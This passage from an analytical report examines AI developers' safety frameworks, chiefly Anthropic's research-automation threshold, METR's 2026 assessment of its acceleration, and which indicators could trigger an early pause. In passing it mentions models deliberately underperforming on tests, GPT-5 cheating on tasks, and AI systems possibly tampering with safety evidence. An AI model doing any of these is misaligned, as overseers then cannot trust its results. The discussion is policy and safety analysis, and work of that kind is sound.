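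### Early thresholds and late ones

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons is a clear exception to the third premise. The company put the matching safeguards in place as a precaution in May 2025, about five months before the start of the acceleration METR later measured. It did not have to stop, because the safeguards were ready. They include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), controls on which users may bypass those classifiers, and rewards for people who find ways around them.

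For new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. It will also write advice for policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. Its table in version 3.1 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's critical cyber rating fits the premise better. The framework calls for the same halt at this rating as at critical self-improvement. In August 2026, when AI was already doing a good deal of the research at leading laboratories, OpenAI first reported signs that a model might reach the critical cyber rating. OpenAI could not have known in 2025 that the events would fall in this order, because cyber capability is not defined by the speed of research and may come before or after research accelerates.

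The early triggers in current safety frameworks do not require a pause, and those that might require one tend to come late. For example, OpenAI's rating for a model as useful as a mid-career engineer would serve quite well as an early trigger if OpenAI had promised to stop on reaching it, but OpenAI has promised only to guard such a model more carefully.

There is a case for this arrangement. Better security is useful as soon as a model can speed up research, because anyone who stole the model would gain the speedup too, and a company can improve its security without pausing development. Google DeepMind recommends more protection for models that accelerate research than for models that help with biological or cyber attacks, which suggests that it takes the risk of theft seriously. But better security does not slow the company's own research or give people more time to check the results.

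### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, came closest to having an early trigger backed by a pause. According to Anthropic's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), that version split research automation into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The upper level required a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

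NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported at the time that Anthropic would need new security protections before it rolled out a model at either level. Anthropic's general promise not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards was also still in force. A model that could do a junior researcher's job might not yet have sped up the whole laboratory much, so a developer that paused at that point would probably have paused fairly early.

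Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced both levels with a single threshold that does not mention entry-level work separately. It also withdrew the general promise to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add thresholds that were earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same measures, but it did not add any.

Version 3.1 did settle an ambiguity. In version 3.0, Anthropic had written of compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one year. Readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient:

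3 × 3 = 9-fold effective growth

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of 9-fold effective growth into one, which requires 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. In general, if progress is k times as fast as the baseline, effective growth in a year is 9 raised to the power k, so k = 1.5 gives 27-fold growth.

The choice of meaning makes a large difference. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about computing power and hardware, making researchers p times as productive speeds up capability progress by a factor of:

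0.5 × √p + 0.5

Researchers would have to be nine times as productive to reach a factor of 2. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated for Mythos Preview would produce a factor of only 1.5. If the threshold meant a doubling of productivity, a fourfold gain would have been well past it, even if the estimate was somewhat exaggerated. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. That may be true of what Anthropic had always meant, but the clarified threshold is much higher than the one understood by anyone who had read it as a doubling of productivity.

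Anthropic also changed its baseline for measuring progress. Version 3.1 uses the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, rather than a fixed historical period such as 2018 to 2024, which outsiders can examine. With the new baseline, a company would not cross the threshold merely by buying far more chips. But nobody can observe this rate, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast its staff would be working without tools that they now use all day.

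The log lists two further versions by the end of May. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 12 November the newest dated entry on the policy page was the August Risk Report.

By then the threshold had apparently become harder to reach. According to Zinner, the policy also compares the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without AI's help, a comparison that is not in version 3.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would expect 10 points of progress a year without AI, and that its fastest sustained pace without AI was 14. Progress would have to reach 28 points a year, instead of 20, to be at least double both figures. This guards against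 mistaking a burst of human progress for automation, but it also lets AI speed up research further before the threshold applies.

### Anthropic's determination in 2026

Anthropic was already having difficulty applying its lower threshold, AI R&D-4, before dropping it. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

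Under the old policy, if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to set out the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about a threshold that mainly required analysis. It would not have worked for a threshold that required a halt, because complying as a precaution would have meant stopping training.

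Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. In that month's Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary, judged it noticeably less confident than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company accepted that AI had made its research significantly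 faster but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace.

In the report Zinner quotes, Anthropic estimated that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup that began in 2025, but it also thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. A threshold that depends on what caused an acceleration is hard to apply when people start the acceleration and AI then sustains it.

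The next estimate came in September, in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more. That would still be below the threshold, unless the true figure was well above 1.5.

Anthropic's later filings for its plan to sell shares to the public were more revealing. Companies going public must tell investors about their main risks, and they can amend their filings as circumstances change. Zinner compared the versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubled pace of progress.

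METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out three days later. METR had seen a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private report's figures, according to Zinner. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual growth, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with the 81-fold required. The difference is far too small for any present method to detect reliably. The public statement that the factor was below two was literally correct. METR nevertheless said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic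 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR did not claim that the models had definitely crossed the threshold. Zinner notes METR's statement that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a firmer conclusion from its separate assessment of acceleration. Zvi quotes her view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time she wrote.

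The baseline alone could account for such a disagreement. Take METR's estimates for October, a 1.9-fold speedup with AI causing about 80 per cent of the increase, and assume for a rough calculation that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. The speed without AI would then be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old pace, and the ratio that matters under version 3.1 is:

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On this calculation, Anthropic was still some way below a doubling in October. At a factor of 3, the top of METR's range, the same steps give 3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1, just above a doubling. The ratio would also be higher if AI had already been helping in the earlier period. The policy's measure differs from a simple comparison of this year's pace with last year's, and the evidence is too uncertain to estimate either very precisely.

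On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

The next day, Anthropic said in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian account that draws on Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two versions.

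The card and the filing are consistent, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the pace of progress the company expects over several. Under Version 3.1, Anthropic can count a doubling that it will "observe or expect", so it doesn't have to wait for finished models to confirm the trend. According to the filing, though, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", which reflect research already done.

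A threshold that counts expected acceleration can apply before the acceleration has fully happened, so it is closer to an early trigger than Google DeepMind's threshold is. But this advantage depends on how accurate the forecast is and when the company acts on it. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so, which at twice the old pace is enough time for nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

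Outsiders also have little way to check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic had not named the future models it had in mind, or said how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic also required METR to leave predictions of future models' scores, among other material, out of its separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the public still cannot judge whether Anthropic declared the threshold too early, too late or at about the right time.

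In a statement of 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. The Mythos 5.2 card contained a similar promise. A week after McCandlish's statement, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had first disclosed the determination to prospective shareholders, in a document that most people interested in AI safety would not normally read.

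### What the determination required

Anthropic's planned response to the threshold does not require it to stop training or using a model. The plan begins with ambitious security research projects that explore unusual ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers. It also includes what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats or worrying behaviour by people and models.

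Anthropic would also systematically examine Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including by studying the model's internal workings and testing whether its auditors can find deliberately hidden faults. The company wants its own staff to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It would publish its progress on this work in Risk Reports and have at least one qualified, impartial outsider review them.

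Some of this work was under way by April, when Anthropic announced that it had launched the security projects. Anthropic sets out much of the plan in detail in its safety roadmap, but describes the goals there as public goals, not hard commitments. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company intends to have these protections in place by the time it reaches the threshold. The policy did not require research to wait for any protections that were not yet in place on 10 November. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

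Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. By then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence. A developer that had to meet this standard before continuing might have to stop for a long time, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

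This threshold could still oblige Anthropic to delay in one way. Anthropic intends it to match its definition of a "highly capable" model, and its remaining promises to delay apply to such models. The November determination doesn't clearly trigger those promises, because it rests on models that Anthropic expects to build, and the company did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold. For the promise that depends on a significant lead, Anthropic would also have to decide that a lead of perhaps a few months was significant.

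The measures that did slow Anthropic down were voluntary. The determination can't have required the delay to its next pretraining run, because Anthropic had disclosed that delay 15 days earlier, in the filing of 26 October. Its 14-day waiting period for new models is not among the responses listed in version 3.1, although that version does state that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. The same worry about automated research may well have led to both the determination and the slowdown.

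If Anthropic had set the threshold at 1.5 times the normal pace instead of twice, the estimate in the Opus 5.5 card would have met it in September. Its public commitments would then have required the same security work, monitoring and reports about two months sooner. Those measures are worth having, but the company could have kept training and using its models as before.

A legislator or a rival might still act on evidence from these reports, even if the developer that published them is not obliged to. In his review of the August document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi says he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. METR's finding that the company had understated its acceleration also came from a review of that report.

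Attaching a pause to the threshold would give it more force, but Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are consistent with the concern that a promised pause discourages a developer from declaring a threshold. In February, when its policy still included the promise to pause, the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold, though it found this hard to rule out. In November, with far less at stake, it declared a threshold based on a forecast, although its newest model had not met it. These two decisions are weak evidence, however, and the models improved considerably between them.

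In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, under which each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's loss curve in reply, though he sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. As of early December, neither company had made such limits a condition for continuing to train.

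## Early indicators of research automation

A developer that wants to tie a pause to research automation needs an indicator that changes before research has sped up much. The fourth premise is that evaluators can find one in time. Several candidates change early, including test scores and the share of code that AI writes, but none of them measures how much faster research is going. Growth in the capability of a company's models is a more direct measure, though at Anthropic it took most of a year to become clear. An early trigger will therefore have to rest on fairly weak evidence.

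### Candidate indicators

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They treat capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research, and use other metrics, such as staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time, to track how much research has been automated in practice. The table lists seven candidate indicators roughly in the order they change. The timings are rough judgements, because nobody has published a record of all seven during an acceleration in AI research.

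| Indicator | When it changes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Before research speeds up | The developer, and evaluators with access to the model |
| Length of tasks completed | Before | The developer, and evaluators with access to the model |
| Share of code written by AI | Before | The developer |
| Computing power used by research agents | Before or during | The developer; outsiders can make rough estimates |
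| Productivity reported by staff | During | The developer |
| Share of research led by AI | During or after | The developer |
| Growth of a capability index | After | Anyone, for released models; the developer, for unreleased ones |

### Tests of what a model can do

Evaluators can test a model on small research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and score the results. They can do this before the company uses the model in its own research, so the scores give very early warning. But most of these tests cover software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas. Chan and colleagues mention one early exception, an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. They also warn that it is unclear how far high scores lead to higher productivity.

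Once a research test is saturated, it can no longer distinguish a useful assistant from a full replacement. Anthropic's best tests had reached this point by August. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a reader of one Anthropic system card who noticed that all the company's research tests were saturated and thought the card did little to rule out an imminent acceleration.

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks, or lower it by testing the model with poor tools. The model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in which AI reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating.

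METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The figure depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The upper end of the estimate at 50 per cent was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. A developer that had promised to pause at eight hours would have had to pause under the upper estimate but not under the central one.

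*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by the Substack writer foxphilip, notes that the error bars have grown with newer models and advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve instead of the latest point. This is sensible for understanding the trend, but a trigger based on the slope would have to wait for several models to show that the slope has changed.

### Records of a developer's own work

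The share of code that AI writes can rise from almost none to almost all without a matching increase in the pace of research, because coding is only part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet that AI generates half of Google's new code. A company's reported share also depends on what it counts, for instance whether it includes lines that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool.

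The amount of code has no ceiling, but it can rise without adding much. Thomas Kwa, of METR, considers what Anthropic's eightfold rise would mean if other work were a strict bottleneck, so that code was useful only in a fixed proportion to it. A researcher who used to spend half her time coding could then at most double her useful output, even if coding took no time at all:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

If researchers produced eight times as much code but at most twice as much useful output, at least three-quarters of the code would add nothing. The bottleneck is unlikely to be that strict, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions. But an outsider who sees only the code count can't tell how strict the bottleneck is.

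Surveys asking staff how much AI helps them are cheap, and a company can run one within days of giving staff a new model, but people judge this badly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. A commitment based on surveys would also need to specify which average it uses. The reader whom wunan quotes gives a median gain of twofold for heavy users at Anthropic and a mean of more than threefold, so the mean would meet a trigger set at 2.5 but the median would not.

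Trials avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they have begun to underestimate how much AI helps. In February, METR (2026) reported that its newer trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest AI users as well, so it thought its estimate was likely a lower bound. Lower pay may have contributed to these gaps, since developers earned $50 an hour in the second study and $150 in the first. If surveys tend to overestimate AI's effect and trials tend to underestimate it, the true value may lie between them.

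To get better answers, a survey that METR (2026) described in May asks people about the value of their work as well as its speed, and how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools. These questions are harder to answer carelessly, but workers who knew their answers could halt their own research would have a reason to give low estimates.

The share of research led by AI is closer to what an early trigger is meant to detect, but it may rise too late. At Anthropic, this share was still below 1 per cent in February 2026, four months after the start of the acceleration that METR later measured. Other causes probably explain some of the early acceleration, since METR thinks they played a large part in late 2025. AI had probably also begun to speed up research well before it led much of it, since Anthropic's staff said that AI still helps mainly as an assistant. A threshold based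 on work in which AI collaborates under close direction would have been reached sooner, but more than 90 per cent of the work was at or above that level by August.

The company also has a lot of discretion over the figure, because it decides what counts as one task and what counts as leading it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

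Two measurements are also too few for a forecast. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent the following February. An S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a technology, reaches 92 per cent by the same date. This assumes that the odds that AI leads a piece of work, which rose from about 0.01 to 0.35, rise by the same factor of 35 again. A trigger set at half of all research would be met in early 2027 on the straight line and before the end of 2026 on the S-shaped curve.

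A company's use of computing power is harder to misjudge than its productivity, because machines record it. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how a company divides its computing power among uses, and its capital share, the part of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They consider both fairly easy for companies to track and suitable for confidential reports to governments. Outsiders could estimate the division of computing power from public sources.

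Heavy use of AI agents doesn't show that they achieve much. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That number could double because agents became cheaper to run, or because staff left them working on problems that staff would once have ignored. A company could also hide research use by recording it as product testing.

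These records can show what the automated research is for. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for all of Anthropic's research and about 12 per cent of the computing power for its AI-driven research. Anthropic considers both figures conservative. Chan and colleagues want companies to track this balance, because automation is more dangerous if it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. They also propose measuring how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has and how many of its errors get past reviewers. A sharp rise in such decisions, along with more defects in the work, could justify a pause even if nobody knew how fast research was progressing.

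### Growth in capability

The growth rate of a capability index shows how fast models are improving, which is what research acceleration describes, so it is the most direct of the seven indicators. But the growth rate can change only after better research has produced better models, and it doesn't show why they are better.

Growth in Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024. A developer that had promised to pause when the index grew 1.5 times as fast as before would have had to stop that year, when AI was doing little of its research. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst points out that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He doubts that AI sped up anyone at a leading laboratory before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025. He suggests that laboratories were expanding new and expensive training methods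 from a very low starting point, which could speed up progress temporarily.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to measure research automation from outside a company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

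The data METR saw covered nearly all the candidate indicators. Zvi quotes METR's list, which includes scores for unreleased models, surveys by team, counts of code, spending on AI agents over time and internal documents on research that AI did autonomously. METR also saw how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become and which staff Anthropic credited with the improvements. It held about 15 interviews with key employees, covering a broad list of topics but not the most sensitive ones. It also met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

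METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. For its overall conclusion, METR compared growth in scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the factor of 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A developer could therefore make its progress look slower from outside by holding back its best models.

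The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals, but it may also have been catching up after a slow start. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Rivals' unreleased models could also matter if METR had no scores for them. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

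AI's role in the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but its more cautious claim was that AI was likely to account for a majority. The assessment also lists reasons the overall figure could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on messier work could be slower. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

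METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, which shows the kinds of evidence that are missing. Zvi infers that the published case is weaker than the one METR saw, which may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can confirm it.

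### Twelvefold and twofold

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

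The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about computing power and hardware, a 12-fold gain for every researcher speeds up capability progress by a factor of:

0.5 × √12 + 0.5 ≈ 2.2

A sixfold gain gives about 1.7. The answers are probably exaggerated, and the assumptions could easily be wrong, but individual gains of this size are compatible with a company moving about twice as fast. The baselines also differ. The polls asked people to imagine working without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with a period when staff already had some help from AI.

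A commitment that confused these quantities would be badly timed. If a developer promised to pause when research was "twice as fast", and staff surveys counted as evidence, the sixfold answers for Mythos 5 would have been three times the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid pausing would cite the capability index instead.

### A trigger based on METR's figures

Suppose Anthropic had promised to pause once METR found that its models were improving fast enough. A rule requiring a pause if the point estimate (the single best estimate) of the factor was above 1.5 would have taken effect in November 2026, when the estimate was 1.9. A rule requiring a point estimate above 2 would not have taken effect, and neither would a rule requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 2, because the lower end was 1.5. The two rules based on point estimates also give different results for some of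 the other published figures.

| Estimate | Above 1.5? | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card: 1.7 | Yes | No |
| METR's main estimate: 1.9 | Yes | No |
| With other developers' models: 1.4 | No | No |
| Lowest result among METR's analyses: 1.1 | No | No |
| Highest result among METR's analyses: 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

The developer and the evaluator would therefore have to agree on the method and the baseline before they knew the result. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30 per cent faster than in the historical period, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.46 (1.9 ÷ 1.3), which is below all three thresholds.

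If only the acceleration that AI caused counts, the result depends on the estimate of AI's share of the increase, which is the weakest part of the assessment. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is above 1.5, but if it caused just over half, the result is about 1.46, which is below. METR's evidence is consistent with both shares.

A false alarm occurs when the developer has to pause although AI has not sped up its research much. A missed alarm occurs when AI has sped up the research substantially but the condition is not met. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor at Anthropic was 1.3 or if it was 3. If it was 1.3, a threshold of 1.5 would have produced a false alarm, and if it was 3, a threshold of 2 would have produced a missed alarm.

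Requiring stronger proof makes false alarms rarer but missed alarms more common. In METR's estimate, the lower end of the interval is 0.4 below the point estimate. If a condition required the lower end to exceed 2, the point estimate would have to be above about 2.4 at the same precision. A developer that doubled its pace and stayed there would probably never meet that condition unless measurement improved.

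The better choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a false alarm loses the developer one month of progress, because the pause is short, and that a missed alarm does harm it values at six months. It should then accept a pause whenever the probability of a real acceleration exceeds:

1 ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 14 per cent

If the pause lasts a year and a false alarm loses 12 months, the required probability is 12 ÷ (12 + 6) ≈ 67 per cent. Sensitive triggers therefore suit short pauses, while a developer facing a year-long pause can reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

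A fixed threshold also gives the developer a reason to word its results carefully. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate of the speedup in the private version of Anthropic's August report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the speedup had passed two overall. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That choice of words would matter far more if a pause were at stake.

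### Why a trend takes time to detect

Any measure of growth looks backwards. Suppose a developer's pace suddenly doubles, and the trigger depends on its average pace over the past 12 months. After *m* months at the new speed, the average is:

(12 − *m* + 2*m*) ÷ 12 = 1 + *m* ÷ 12

The average reaches 1.5 after six months and 2 only after a year. An outside review as long as METR's would add nearly three months from start to publication. Even with the threshold at 1.5, the developer would then have worked at double speed for about nine months before it had to pause, making as much progress as it ordinarily would in a year and a half.

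A shorter period gives faster warning but more errors. Suppose the index normally rises by one point a month, and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. If evaluators compare two models a year apart, the standard error of the measured pace is √2 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.24 points a month. With models six months apart, it doubles to 0.47. If the true pace has not changed and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of measuring a pace above 1.5 points a month rises from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

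The real delay at Anthropic was longer than in the example. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but the first public estimate of 1.5 or higher seems to have appeared 11 months later, in the Opus 5.5 system card. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company would have made about 21 months of ordinary progress in those 11 months. The delay was partly because the acceleration started gradually and little public data was available, so an evaluator with access to unreleased models could probably have seen the change sooner. The evaluator would still have needed several of those models to tell a new trend from one unusually good result.

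Forecasts could remove some of the delay, and Anthropic relied on one when it declared its own threshold met. But according to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A commitment that depended on such forecasts would have missed the acceleration that METR then found.

### Several indicators and an outside judge

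Combining indicators that fail for different reasons can reduce both false alarms and missed accelerations. Suppose that each of three indicators has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 30 per cent chance of missing a real acceleration, and that these errors are independent. If the developer has to pause when at least two indicators pass their thresholds, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3 per cent and the chance of a missed acceleration to about 22 per cent. If one indicator is enough, the chance of a missed acceleration falls to about 3 per cent, but the chance of a false alarm rises to about 27 per cent.

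Real indicators are not fully independent. Code counts, staff surveys and spending on agents all rise when a company becomes enthusiastic about AI, whether or not the work gets better, so using all three is little better than using one. A better trigger would combine a record of how much research AI does with a measure of how fast capabilities grow. In 2024 the Epoch index was growing much faster, but AI still did little research, so a trigger that required both signs would have avoided a false alarm. By August 2026 both signs were present at Anthropic. Requiring both delays the pause until the later sign appears.

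Chan and colleagues also favour a combination of metrics, because no single one tracks automation perfectly and the strengths of one can offset the weaknesses of another. They do not offer a formula for turning their metrics into a decision. It would be hard to write one that held up for long, because developers keep changing how they work and tests that were hard last year are easy now.

An outside judge can adapt, unlike a formula. METR added unreleased models to the index, gave little weight to the Slack polls and asked what besides AI could have caused the acceleration. A rule written a year earlier might not have provided for any of these steps. A judge is also harder to game, because the developer doesn't know exactly which evidence will be decisive.

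However, METR could begin only after Anthropic agreed to give it access. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that expected an unwelcome answer could have waited to start. Evaluators also disagree, as METR's staff did, and a developer that chose its own evaluator could look for one with a high standard of proof. Evaluators who already work inside the company would at least not have to wait for access.

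The faster indicators could trigger a review, and a judge could then decide whether the developer has to pause. For example, a large jump in task length or in computing power for agents might trigger a review within days. A false alarm would take up evaluators' time but stop no research. But if the review took 12 weeks, a developer moving at twice its old speed would make nearly six months of progress by its old standard before the judge decided, unless the commitment also limited what it could do in the meantime.

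The commitment would also have to specify what happens when the judge is unsure, since the answer may well be a range like METR's 1.3 to 3. With a threshold of 2, that range would require a pause if the developer has to show that it is below the threshold, but research could continue if the judge has to show that the developer is above it.

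## The case for pausing later

The fifth premise is that a pause is worth having as soon as an early trigger would start it. Many people who want a pause at some stage would rather wait for more capable models, which researchers could study and use for safety research. Waiting is the better plan if AI speeds up safety research a lot and developers would still stop when the time came. But it is doubtful that they would stop, and this can make an early pause the better choice even if a later one would achieve much more.

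Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), lists four reasons people give for waiting: the best AI will help most with safety research, each pause uses up a limited willingness to pause, an early pause might provoke a public backlash, and current models aren't dangerous yet. Grace doubts all four. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that developers and governments would find it harder to stop once AI could do most jobs at least as well as skilled people.

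Neither Grace nor Dickens specifies what the pause would involve. One of Grace's readers objected to this, and another took her to be asking whether people have a good reason not to start now, whatever kind of pause they would want later. Dickens argues against waiting until AI reaches human level, which would be very late, since AI can speed up research long before it can do most jobs. His argument is therefore weaker against waiting just another year.

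### Working with more capable models

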